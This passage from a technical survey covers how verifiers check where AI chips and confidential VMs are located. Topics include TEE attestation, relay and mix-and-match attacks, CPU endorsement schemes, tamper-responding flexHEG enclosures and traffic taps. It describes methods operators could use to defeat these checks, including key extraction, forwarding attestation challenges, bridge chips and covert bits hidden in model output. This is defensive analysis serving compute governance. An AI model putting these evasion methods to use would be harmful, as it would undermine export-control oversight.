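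*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a newer, software-only attack that requires no interposer. It targets EPYC Milan, a generation of server CPUs that AMD introduced in 2021. The researchers used a flaw in how the CPU decrypts firmware to run their own code on its security processor. They then exploited weak access controls on the chip's fuses to read the secret seed from which the CPU derives its attestation keys.

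The seed is more useful to an attacker than a single attestation key. AMD's attestation key depends on the firmware version, so an update normally gives the CPU a new one. An attacker with the seed can also calculate the keys for later versions, and could use them to sign a report describing a vulnerable machine as fully updated. New firmware would not make that chip's reports trustworthy again, so a verifier would have to reject the chip.

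The attack applies to Milan, an older CPU generation that a verifier can refuse to accept. But it weakens the assumption that only someone with physical access can extract a CPU's root secret. A verifier that accepts any genuine Milan CPU is exposed to anyone who can carry out the attack on one of them.

Since TEE.fail, some services have begun checking a CPU's location as well as its authenticity. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that confidential virtual machines prove what code they run but not where, and that separate evidence is needed to show they are at a secure site.

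## Tying evidence to a particular machine and building

Measurements can't show where a machine is, because they describe software that anyone can copy. Google, for example, publishes the firmware that its confidential virtual machines (CVMs) boot. As *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out, anyone with a suitable Intel server can boot that firmware in a basement and get a quote with the same measurements as one from Google's data centre.

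To tell the two apart, a verifier needs a statement from someone who knows where the server is, and a way to tie that statement to the CPU's evidence. One proposal does this with a TPM in the server, and several others use signed or published identifiers of approved CPUs.

### A second root of trust in the server

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) combines evidence from the CPU maker and the cloud provider. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) describe the design and a prototype on Google Cloud in *Proof of Cloud*. Most of them work at Flashbots, whose services include BuilderNet, one of the systems TEE.fail targeted.

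The provider's evidence comes from a TPM on the server board. Each TPM has a permanent endorsement key, and the provider issues a certificate stating that the TPM with that key is in its data centre. The TPM signs its reports, called quotes, with separate attestation keys linked to the endorsement key.

A TPM records what the server boots in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can't write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register with the hash, v, of the next component:

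PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ v).

The final value therefore depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. Intel TDX keeps similar registers in the CPU for each CVM.

Virtual machines normally use a virtual TPM (vTPM), which in this design is a program on the host. DCEA has to show that this program runs on an approved host with a certified TPM:

1. When the server starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and the vTPM program and records the results in PCRs 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
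2. The vTPM creates an attestation key and seals it to those two registers, so the key works only while they hold the approved values. A server that boots a modified hypervisor can't use the key.
3. The physical TPM signs a hash of the vTPM's public key, which links that key to the provider's certificate.
4. The CVM puts a hash of the same public key in the user-data field of its CPU quote.
5. The verifier checks the two quotes and compares them.

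Let pk_T and sk_T be the vTPM's public and private attestation keys, and n the verifier's nonce. In the formal version of the protocol, the CVM computes

b = H(pk_T ‖ n).

The CPU and the vTPM then sign one quote each:

Q = Sign(sk_CPU, (m_CVM, b))

T = Sign(sk_T, (PCRs, n)).

The verifier accepts if four conditions hold:

- the certificates for Q lead to Intel, and those for T lead to the cloud provider;
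- T contains n, and the hash of pk_T and n equals b;
- PCRs 17 and 18 show an approved hypervisor and vTPM;
- the vTPM's record of what the CVM booted agrees with the CPU's record in Q.

To check the last condition, the verifier compares registers that cover the same software. For example, PCRs 2 to 5 cover the kernel and boot settings, which TDX records in one of its own registers. The values may not match directly, so a program in the CVM can use the vTPM's event log to compute values that match.

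### The mix-and-match attack

Suppose F is a server in the attacker's basement with a genuine TDX CPU, and M is an honest server in the provider's data centre. The attacker runs the customer's CVM on F, where an interposer can read its memory traffic. The provider hasn't certified any TPM in F, so F's host forwards every TPM request to M and returns M's responses. The verifier receives a genuine CPU quote from F and a genuine TPM quote from M. Rezabek and colleagues call this cuckoo attack on the TPM evidence a mix-and-match proxy attack.

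The key hash should expose it. If F's CVM put the hash of F's vTPM key in its quote, b won't match, because M's vTPM signed T with a different key. The attacker can't copy M's key to F, because the key is sealed to M's TPM.

This check depends on how the CVM obtains the key. In the formal version, the CVM requests a TPM quote from the host and hashes whichever public key the host returns with it. F's host can forward that request to M too, and then the CVM hashes M's key and b matches. Sealing doesn't prevent this, because the key stays in M, which signs the relayed request.

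M's software then has to stop the relay. If the attacker modifies M's hypervisor to accept requests from F, PCRs 17 and 18 change and M's vTPM can no longer sign. The attacker could instead rent a virtual machine on M and run a forwarding program there. The rented machine's vTPM should show different software from the customer's CVM, so the register comparison would fail. The attack could still work if the approved hypervisor accepts outside requests, or if the forwarding program can start without changing a register. A verifier therefore has to know both the approved software's hash and what that software allows.

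Matching registers don't prove that both quotes came from one machine. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that two servers with the same software have the same register values, and they rely on the TPM's certificate to identify the machine. But in this attack the certificate identifies M, while Intel's quote contains an identifier for F's CPU. If the provider recorded which CPU shares a machine with each TPM, the verifier could detect the mismatch. Rezabek and colleagues don't include this comparison in their list of checks for the verifier.

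### Managed and bare-metal servers

DCEA covers two kinds of rental. In the managed setting, the cloud provider runs the hypervisor and the vTPM, and the customer gets only a CVM. In the bare-metal setting, the customer rents a whole server and someone other than the provider installs the hypervisor, which the verifier has no reason to trust. Rezabek and colleagues list six types of attack, A1 to A6, and consider most of them relevant only to bare metal.

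| Attack | What the attacker does | Setting | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: Relay | Forwards TPM requests to another machine | Bare metal | Nonces, the key hash and the sealed key |
| A2: Forgery | Invents a TPM quote or false register values | Both | The attacker lacks the signing key |
| A3: Measurement inconsistency | Tries to hide a difference between the TPM's registers and the CPU's | Both | The verifier compares the two sets |
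| A4: Interception | Alters messages between the CVM, the vTPM and the physical TPM | Bare metal | Signatures on the quotes |
| A5: Substitution | Presents another machine's TPM certificate or a different attestation key | Bare metal | The certificate chain and the key hash |
| A6: Component compromise | Runs a modified vTPM | Bare metal | PCRs 17 and 18 change, so the key stops working |

The managed setting has fewer attacks on the list because the verifier trusts the provider more. The provider controls both the vTPM and the certificates, so the evidence is only as reliable as the provider's operations. On bare metal, the hardware measures the host software, so a verifier can also detect a hypervisor modified to spy on the CVM. But the verifier needs to know which measurements to expect from a good hypervisor, so Rezabek and colleagues want the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware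 to be open source.

Few of the five providers compared supported the bare-metal version. Only Google fully offered both settings with Intel TDX. Azure offered TDX only in managed form. It also has an extra software layer between its hypervisor and the CVM, which complicates the comparison because the vTPM and the CPU may measure different components.

### What the proof assumes and what the checks cost

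Rezabek and colleagues also argue, in a formal proof, that no outside observer could tell DCEA apart from an imaginary TEE that can truthfully report that it is in the cloud, even if the attacker controls the host. The proof assumes that the CPUs and TPMs are genuine, that the provider issues correct certificates, and that nobody tampers with the hardware. One step also relies on a method that is a conjecture in the underlying mathematical framework.

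According to the proof, the attacker can't get a valid TPM quote from another machine because the key is sealed. Sealing does prevent the attacker from using M's key on F, but in a relay the attacker forwards the request to M, which uses its own key. The proof therefore covers the mix-and-match attack only if M's approved software refuses the forwarded request.

The checks are fast enough to run once for each customer connection. Over 500 runs, a vTPM quote took about 0.3 seconds on average and a physical TPM quote about 0.55 seconds. Comparing the registers took about 0.2 seconds. The TDX quote took about 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud but 1.1 seconds on the researchers' own server, possibly because the configurations differed.

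Rezabek and colleagues report a total of about 0.6 seconds, which is close to the sum of the cloud figures:

0.3 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.55 seconds.

The bare-metal figures add up to about 1.85 seconds, although a server could save time by producing the two quotes in parallel.

### Endorsing the CPU directly

The simpler proposals do not use a TPM. Every TDX quote comes with an Intel certificate containing a CPU identifier, so someone who knows where the CPU is can vouch for that identifier.

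*TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation managing a server use its own certificates to tie evidence to that machine. An administrator reads the CPU's identifier from data signed by the manufacturer, then issues a certificate for it. Later, a verifier attests the CVM as usual, takes the identifier from the evidence, and checks that it matches the one in the organisation's certificate. The organisation certifies the identifier instead of the attestation key because the key changes with firmware updates.

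If the attacker sends F's quote with M's certificate, the identifiers differ and the check fails. It also fails if the attacker has used an interposer to extract F's signing key, because Intel's certificate ties that key to F's identifier. With the key, the attacker can forge the measurements in a quote but can't make the quote appear to come from M. The check would therefore stop someone from using a key extracted from a server at home to impersonate a machine in a reputable data centre.

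The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests, not counting the time to produce the quote and send it over the network, steps any attestation requires.

Intel has designed a similar scheme, the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines it as a signed statement that a server with a given identifier belongs to a named owner. The server generates this identifier when it first starts. If the owner resets it, old endorsements no longer match the server.

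Resetting a CPU's identifier is useful if someone extracted the CPU's key before the server reached the data centre. A quote signed with the old key would contain the old identifier, for which the new owner has issued no endorsement. *TEE Anchor* lists resettable identifiers as future work.

POE is new. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers from a server's certificates and quotes. Owners still need to issue endorsements and get them to verifiers.

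Google already offers a more limited service for its TDX machines. According to Flashbots, it publishes a registry of CPU identifiers that a verifier can check with a single web request. Before the registry existed, a TDX quote from Google Cloud came with no statement from Google that the machine was in its data centre. Flashbots has added the check to its verification software but would prefer POE, which any hosting company could use.

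In all of these schemes, the company that runs the data centre can vouch for itself. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead maintains a shared database, which *TEE Anchor* describes as a signed registry that links CPU identifiers to physical locations. Several independent organisations manage it, and additions require a majority vote. When *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reviewed the alliance, only its basic level was operating, in which people visit a site to confirm that particular hardware is there. The alliance also plans a level based on DCEA and another with continuous monitoring.

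| Scheme | Who vouches | What stops F from using M's status |
|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The cloud provider, for the TPM | The key hash, the register comparison and M's approved software |
| TEE Anchor | The organisation that manages the server | F's CPU identifier isn't in M's certificate |
| POE | The owner, or an issuer acting for it | No endorsement matches F's identifier |
| Google's registry | Google | F's CPU identifier isn't in the registry |
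| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | F's CPU identifier isn't in the registry |

Checking the CPU's identifier counters the mix-and-match attack more directly than comparing registers, because it identifies the CPU running the CVM. Unlike the other schemes, DCEA provides evidence about the hypervisor. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach conclude in their 2026 follow-up that neither POE nor DCEA is sufficient alone. POE may be enough when one company owns the server and runs its host software. If the owner and the host operator are separate parties that don't trust each other, the customer also needs to know what the hypervisor is doing.

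As with composite attestation, F can still relay a complete set of evidence from M, so the verifier has to make sure that its encrypted connection also ends at M. *TEE Anchor* argues that its certificates help with this too, assuming that only a physical attack could leak the connection's private key. That assumption excludes the software flaws and weak random numbers that Sardar and colleagues worry about.

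### Endorsements that go out of date

An endorsement can become false if someone moves the server after it is signed. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe a dishonest data-centre operator who removes an endorsed machine from the building. The machine keeps its identifier, so it continues to pass verification until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its records.

Intel's tool for generating endorsements makes them valid for five years by default. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods because their format has no built-in way to revoke an endorsement. *TEE Anchor* includes a revocation list, which the organisation can update without waiting for the CPU maker. But the organisation has to notice that the machine has gone and be willing to report it.

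DCEA has a similar weakness. The TPM travels with the server, and its registers record software, so they wouldn't change if someone moved the server to another building and started it with the same configuration.

### What AMD systems and GPUs lack

AMD's SEV-SNP records a CVM's measurements at launch but has no equivalent of TDX's runtime registers, so a verifier can't make DCEA's full comparison. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach suggest approximating it by including hashes of the software that loads later in the CVM's start-up command. Arm's design has suitable registers, but no chips that use it are on the market yet.

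AMD CPUs are easier to identify because their attestation reports contain a unique chip identifier, so an organisation can vouch for the chip with TEE Anchor. AMD can also provide a cloud company with signing keys whose certificates identify that company. *TEE Anchor* notes that AMD intends these keys for cloud providers and doesn't appear to offer them to others. AMD hasn't announced an equivalent of POE, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

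*CCxTrust* (Shang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to pair a TPM with an AMD CPU. Its prototype combines SEV-SNP and TPM evidence in one composite report, partly to stop an attacker from joining separate reports. Rezabek and colleagues consider this attack similar to the one they study, but their attacker also owns and coordinates several machines.

None of these endorsements protects a CPU whose secrets can leak through software. If an intruder used the attack on AMD's Milan CPUs against an endorsed machine, they could forge reports with the secrets of an approved chip. The verifier would accept those reports until the organisation revoked its endorsement.

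Methods for tying evidence to a particular machine are less developed for GPUs than for CPUs. Shang and colleagues include GPUs in their architecture, but their prototype covers only the CPU and the TPM. TEE Anchor supports four CPU technologies and no GPUs. An organisation could in principle certify the device identifier in NVIDIA's reports. But the GPU has no registers that record the host's boot process, so its report would not show that someone had moved it.

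For now, a verifier has to infer the GPU's location by combining an endorsement of the CPU with composite attestation. This inference fails if someone extracts the CPU's signing key.

### When the owner is the suspect

All these schemes rely on the physical security of the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues defend this reliance by arguing that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its customers' machines.

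The schemes are most useful when the company running a service doesn't own the building. Suppose an AI company promises to process medical records in CVMs on Google Cloud. Its users have no contract with Google and can't tell from an ordinary quote whether the company is using a server in its own office. With Google's registry, they can check that the CPU belongs to Google, whose guards make it hard for the AI company, the suspected attacker here, to open the server and attach an interposer.

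One reader of *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* objected that its argument amounts to admitting that TEEs don't work and trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon instead. The author replied that large providers do keep attackers away from their machines, but conceded that a government could still compel a provider to cooperate.

An export-control official may suspect the building's owner, who can use an interposer to extract an endorsed server's key. Quotes signed with that key will match the endorsement no matter which country they are signed in. The owner can also move the endorsed server itself. If the owner issues the endorsements, the official has only the owner's word for where the server is.

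An independent party could vouch instead. Bronk and colleagues allow someone other than the owner to issue a POE, so an inspector could sign one after visiting the site. The inspector would need a way to make sure nobody opened or moved the server afterward. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a certifying authority could vouch for hardware outside the cloud by combining attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion detectors, but they didn't build or test such a system. The official would have to trust the enclosure to reveal an attack by someone who has the server for months at a time.

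## Attestation hardware that does not depend on the host

An inspector who vouches for a server's location needs some assurance that nobody will open the server after the visit. The proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) would provide it by sealing each AI chip in an enclosure that detects tampering, together with a small processor that answers the verifier's challenges. The verifier would still rely on the host controllers, but only to deliver messages.

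### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes flexHEGs, which are designed for agreements between rival states. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, where it can inspect data and instructions passing in either direction. It checks them against agreed rules and signs a statement of the result. For example, it could certify that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model.

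A separate processor is easier to audit than an AI chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that it can be smaller and simpler, and that its makers can publish the design without giving away trade secrets. But TEE.fail showed what can happen to a signing key when the owner of a machine can reach the wiring around the processor, so the design also needs an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne discuss several types:

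- A tamper-evident enclosure shows signs of an attack that an inspector can find later.
- A tamper-responding enclosure senses the attack and erases the keys inside. It can also destroy the AI chip, for instance by discharging a capacitor into it.
- An enclosure with a physically unclonable function derives the key from its own physical properties, such as the electrical behaviour of a mesh in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes the key.

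A tamper-responding enclosure might measure the resistance of a fine conductor that winds through its walls, and use extra sensors to detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. A battery keeps the sensors running when someone disconnects the power. An enclosure that derives its key from its own unclonable physical properties needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, and a fast attack could finish before then.

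If an official only wants truthful reports, erasing the keys is enough, because a chip without keys can't sign anything and the official can treat it as missing. Destroying it matters when the aim is to stop an owner who has openly broken the agreement from using the chip.

AI chips are harder to seal than the small security modules that already have such enclosures. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to get through the wall without leaving room for a probe. Parts also fail. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that had 466 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have an interruption about every

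(16,000 × 54) / (466 × 72) ≈ 26 days.

Meta attributed most unexpected interruptions to hardware, though not every interruption means a broken part. A sealed rack would therefore need spare chips inside, or a way for technicians to open it under supervision.

It is also unclear how well the enclosures would resist attack. In April 2025, four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers extracted a key from an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. A smuggler would have to pay that cost for every chip.

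### The interlock

A guarantee processor that observes the chip from outside its main data path may receive false readings. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, a component on that path that all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through. The verifier then doesn't need to understand or trust the chip's internal workings. The interlock also encrypts data leaving the enclosure. By controlling the keys, the guarantee processor determines which other chips can read the data.

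The network card is a promising place for an interlock because it already carries traffic between servers and operators can replace it. Amazon uses its own Nitro cards to isolate virtual machines from one another, and NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 card has programmable processors and built-in encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second. The main obstacle is that large cloud companies have built their own systems for managing and encrypting their networks, which would be expensive to replace.

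However, some of a GPU's traffic doesn't pass through the network card. In NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs exchange data over NVLink through switches in the same rack, bypassing the card. The BMC also has a separate management network. A network-card interlock could therefore control everything only if the enclosure surrounded all the GPUs that NVLink connects and every other cable through the enclosure's wall was blocked or monitored.

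Moving the interlock closer to the chip would cover more traffic but require more encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations per byte, compared with an H100's capacity of 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second. For NVLink's 900 gigabytes per second, the load is

(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power. The same calculation gives about 0.5% for traffic over PCIe and 11% for traffic to the GPU's own memory. Dedicated encryption hardware could lower these figures.

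### One attestation and two attempted relays

Suppose the genuine chip G shares an enclosure in machine M with a guarantee processor, P. When the manufacturer sealed the enclosure, it recorded the public keys of G and P as a pair. The components that Petrie and Aarne describe could carry out an attestation like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, n, and M's host carries it to the interlock.
2. P reads the enclosure's sensors to see whether anyone has tampered with it.
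3. P passes n to G over a connection inside the enclosure, and G returns its usual signed report, E.
4. P signs the nonce, a hash of the report, its own firmware measurements m_P, the state of the enclosure s, and a public key pk for the session: A = Sign(sk_P, (n, H(E), m_P, s, pk)).
5. The host returns A and E. The verifier checks both signatures and confirms that the manufacturer's record pairs G with P.

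The host handles messages only in the first and last steps, and it can't alter A or E without breaking a signature.

Suppose machine F has its own sealed guarantee processor but no working AI chip, and an attacker wants to borrow G's report, as TEE.fail did with a GPU in another computer. In step 3, F's guarantee processor requests the report over a connection inside F's enclosure. An intruder who reprograms the BMC or operating system can't redirect the request to M, because neither is on that connection. To redirect it, the operator would have to open the enclosure, which should erase the key that F needs for step 4. Stolen CPU keys wouldn't help either, because the CPU doesn't sign anything in this exchange.

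The attacker could instead make F an empty box that forwards the verifier's whole challenge to M. Every check would then pass, including the one on the enclosure. Like a record of chip keys, a record of which enclosure belongs in which machine would stop an intruder but not an operator who had moved the enclosure from F to M without opening it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG chips could be designed to run only after showing that they are near trusted landmarks. This would require separate evidence of distance.

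One version of the protocol makes this second relay harder to hide if G is doing useful work. Before chips in a cluster can exchange data, their guarantee processors need one another's public keys. In this version, each guarantee processor requests the keys from an outside governance system, which must approve the connection. If a smuggler claimed that G was idle in a warehouse while it was training a model abroad, the system would have a record of G joining a cluster. In the other version, each guarantee processor looks up the keys in a local table, so no such record exists.

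### Where the guarantee processor has to be

The first relay fails only because P and G are joined. An attacker who can get between a guarantee processor and the chip it attests can relay messages there instead. For example, if the guarantee processor is a card in one of F's ordinary expansion slots, the operator can put an interposer between the card and the GPU's slot and forward the card's requests to G in M. The card would then sign G's report as if it came from a GPU in F. This is Parno's problem with the card in place of Alice's computer.

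The manufacturer can join the two cryptographically by giving each the other's public key and having them encrypt everything they exchange. The interposer then can't substitute a different chip, but the operator could still make the link longer, leaving P in F while G works in M. This would slow G down considerably if G accepts data only through P, because the longer link would have to carry all of G's traffic. If G can also receive work by another route, the link only has to carry a few attestation messages. A cryptographic join therefore shows which chip P attests for, but a physical join is needed to show that the two are in the same place.

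| Placement | What an attacker must do to reach the link | Cost and retrofitting |
|---|---|---|
| On the AI chip itself | Alter wiring inside the chip, which probably takes a tool such as a focused ion beam | The chipmaker has to redesign each chip; impossible to retrofit |
| Separate chip in the same package | Open the package without damaging it | Needs the chipmaker's help; space near the AI chip is scarce; impractical to retrofit |
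| Same sealed enclosure | Get through the wall without setting off the sensors | Outside companies could retrofit it; cooling and repairs are difficult |
| Network card without an enclosure | Open the server | Operators can replace the card; NVLink traffic bypasses it |
| Plug-in card | Open the server, or possibly reprogram components that route the card's requests | Easiest to retrofit; NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks such cards from reading GPU memory |

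Petrie and Aarne don't give a price for each placement, but they roughly estimate that developers would tolerate an added cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% if regulations required it. Adding the hardware to all leading chip designs might take one to four years, and older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Because they want flexHEGs in large-scale use by 2027, they favour retrofits.

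A weakness of retrofitting is that someone can divert chips before the guarantee processor is fitted, and a smuggler's existing stock would never receive one. If the processor is built into the chip, every chip leaves the factory with it.

### Accelerators that authenticate one another

AI accelerators could also check each other directly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for protecting valuable models from the most capable state attackers. It would require accelerators to authenticate one another before exchanging data, "without host-mediated trust". Each would have its own identity key and sign firmware measurements, as the H100 does.

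The draft goes further than current confidential computing. The accelerator would control which parts of its memory the host can read, and it would have to block the host's access before decrypting any incoming data. It would also encrypt all traffic to other accelerators. Tamper protection would cover the compute cores as well as the security processor, because the cores work on unencrypted data.

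If accelerator A is meant to communicate with accelerator B, a compromised host can't substitute a third chip for B, because that chip lacks B's key. But A still needs a trustworthy list of keys to accept. If the host supplies the list, it can add the key of a chip it controls.

Authentication also doesn't establish that B is in the same room as A. For that, Thiergart and colleagues rely on physical security. They require machines that hold model weights to be in a single secure facility, with guarded entrances and at least two authorised people present whenever anyone is inside. This is sensible for an AI company protecting its own models, but an export-control official can't rely on guards employed by the organisation under suspicion.

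Existing chips don't meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note, for example, that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on a TEE in the CPU. They cite a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that removes the CPU from the trusted components. They want AI companies to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029, but list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question.

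### Fixed groups of chips

Mutual authentication also makes it possible to limit which chips work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. In a more flexible version, each chip authenticates the others and limits how many it will communicate with. Only a trusted authority can raise that limit.

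A fixed group would make smuggling individual chips less useful. If the operator moved G from F to M, G could still answer relayed challenges, but it couldn't exchange data quickly with the chips already in M. To keep G's fast connections, the operator would have to move the whole group.

The limit on group size is easier to evade, because one compromised member can act as a bridge. Suppose an operator has two groups and wants to train a single model on both. Each group keeps a copy of the model and processes half the data, producing a set of proposed changes to the model, called a gradient. The groups then need only the average,

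g = (g₁ + g₂) / 2,

before starting the next step. If the operator has broken the limit on one chip in each group, those two chips can exchange g₁ and g₂ and pass the average to the others. The remaining chips never communicate with an unauthorised chip, so their attestation reports would show nothing wrong. With most other restrictions, the operator would have to break every chip.

A bridge is limited by its bandwidth, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that training methods that need less communication are improving. The operator may also be able to route data through the CPU instead of the restricted connections, though more slowly.

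A compromised chip can do other damage in the flexHEG protocol. Each chip encrypts its outgoing data with one key and gives that key to every intended recipient. One compromised recipient could therefore read the sender's traffic or forge messages that appear to come from the sender. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a hash of their past traffic with their private keys. This could expose forgeries but wouldn't prevent eavesdropping.

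Repairs create another vulnerability. When a chip in a fixed group fails, someone has to authorise a replacement, and an attacker who controlled that process could add any chip to the group. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether a secure replacement process is possible.

### Why confidence in the hardware is hard to obtain

All these designs assume that the security hardware does what its makers claim. In a RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues say that features built into AI chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any verification method. But they also find that these features face severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust.

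Publishing the chip's design only partly solves the problem, because the factory may have built something else. Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design. Researchers would also have to develop thoroughly vetted designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing, and persuade the makers of leading AI chips to adopt them. Insecure chips already in use might need replacing.

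The same doubts apply to a guarantee processor. An intact enclosure does not protect the key inside it if the manufacturer kept a copy. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state involved in the design could introduce a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser. One of their remedies is to use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accept a result only when at least two agree. That would work if only one were compromised, but all three would still depend on the same enclosure and the same connection to the AI chip.

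Baker and colleagues conclude that people will probably be able to circumvent both on-chip features and external devices until research advances substantially. They recommend several independent layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and staff interviews. Whistleblowers need no new technology and could report a warehouse of dummy servers, although nobody can predict how many would come forward.

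### Tapping all traffic without a trusted processor

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published through Oxford University's AI governance programme, proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The design tries to avoid the need for hardware that both sides trust. Each side supplies devices that it trusts and can watch what the other side's devices send. The paper cites a survey which found that no single method of checking chip manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

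Outgoing traffic passes through a gateway on every link to the outside world:

1. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet that could hide a message, such as arbitrary connection numbers, and releases packets on a fixed schedule.
2. A processor hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of the hashes. The operator can then confirm that nothing else is leaving.
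4. Later, the verifier selects a hash and demands the original data. The operator sends the data to a secure cluster, which reruns the workload and checks the result without showing the data to the verifier.

The gateway needs random numbers for the first step, and either side could hide messages in numbers it chose itself. Each side therefore commits to a secret value, a and b, before either reveals it, and the gateway uses

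r = a ⊕ b,

where ⊕ compares the two values bit by bit. As long as one side picks its value at random, the other can't control r.

Storage would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs would require storing at most 200 petabytes of hashes a year for the verifier and 1,260 petabytes of data for the operator. Hard drives for the operator's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of a data centre of that size.

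A tap at F's site could provide evidence of a relay, because F has to send the nonce out and receive a report. But a nonce is only 256 bits, and small messages are the hardest to stop. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, or word fragment, that a language model produces. A nonce would fit in 2,560 tokens, which one GPU could generate in just over a second at the speed they assume. The report could come back hidden in users' prompts, since the design places no limit on incoming covert messages. The operator would need some working GPUs at the site to produce the cover traffic, so this method wouldn't work at a warehouse containing only dummies.

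The same channel could carry much more from a large site. In the worst case, with 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, it would carry

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the model's output exactly reproducible could close most of this gap, because the verifier could then detect any altered token.

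The tap also can't detect undeclared machines. If G is in a secret data centre abroad, no gateway records its traffic, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the search for such sites to other methods. Even at a declared site, inspectors have to make sure that no information leaves by radio, power line or any other route around the gateway. The gateway is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of forbidden computation out of the building, but it doesn't prevent the computation itself.

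### What exists and what is still on paper

None of these sources reports a complete working system, though some of the components are already in use.

| Design | Built or in use | Still on paper |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | A prototype that measures power use; sealed enclosures for small cryptographic devices | A guarantee processor and AI chip in one tamper-responding enclosure |
| Network-card interlock | Network cards with fast encryption; Amazon's Nitro cards | A card that enforces flexHEG rules |
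| SL5 accelerators | Partial features in commercial chips; the Ascend-CC research design | An accelerator that meets the full draft |
| Fixed groups | Management software that reports how a cluster is connected | Limits that withstand a hostile operator |
| Site-wide tap | A software simulation of the gateway; commercial splitters and network taps | The complete gateway and verification cluster |

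Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link, but other researchers have built packet-cleaning devices that run at full link speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. A flexHEG would take longer because it has to fit around a hot, expensive chip whose maker may not cooperate.

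## Response time and physical fingerprints as tests for relaying

The time a reply takes gives the verifier some evidence of how far away a sealed enclosure is. When F forwards a challenge to G in M, the signal has to travel to M and back, no faster than light. If a valid answer arrives quickly enough, the verifier can rule out a distant M. Cryptographers call this distance bounding.

### How response time limits distance

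Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Let t be the time between sending the challenge and receiving the answer, p the least time the chip needs to compute the answer, and v the speed of the signal. The signal has to go out and back in the time that remains, so the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ v(t − p) / 2.

If the chip computed its answer instantly, a reply after 1 millisecond would put it within 100 km of the verifier, and a reply after 1 microsecond would put it within 100 metres. Relaying over a distance x adds at least 2x/v to the response time, where v is the signal speed.

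| Distance from F to M | Example | Minimum delay a relay adds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Two racks in one room | 0.1 microseconds |
| 100 m | Opposite ends of a building | 1 microsecond |
| 100 km | Gdansk and Kaliningrad | 1 millisecond |
| 2,500 km | Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen | 25 milliseconds |

Unlike firmware measurements or CPU endorsements, a time limit on answers can catch an operator who forwards challenges to a genuine, unmodified chip in another country. Only a fast answer is informative, because a slow one may come from a distant chip, a congested network or a host that held the message back.

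### Why a relay within one building goes unnoticed

Suppose a chip usually takes between 20 and 22 milliseconds to sign a report. The verifier has to accept answers that take 22 milliseconds, or it would reject some reports that weren't relayed. Whenever G signs in 20 milliseconds, the operator has 2 milliseconds to spare, enough for a relay of 200 km. Real variation can be much larger. Rezabek and colleagues timed TDX quotes on two servers and found a difference of about a second, which is enough to cover any distance on Earth.

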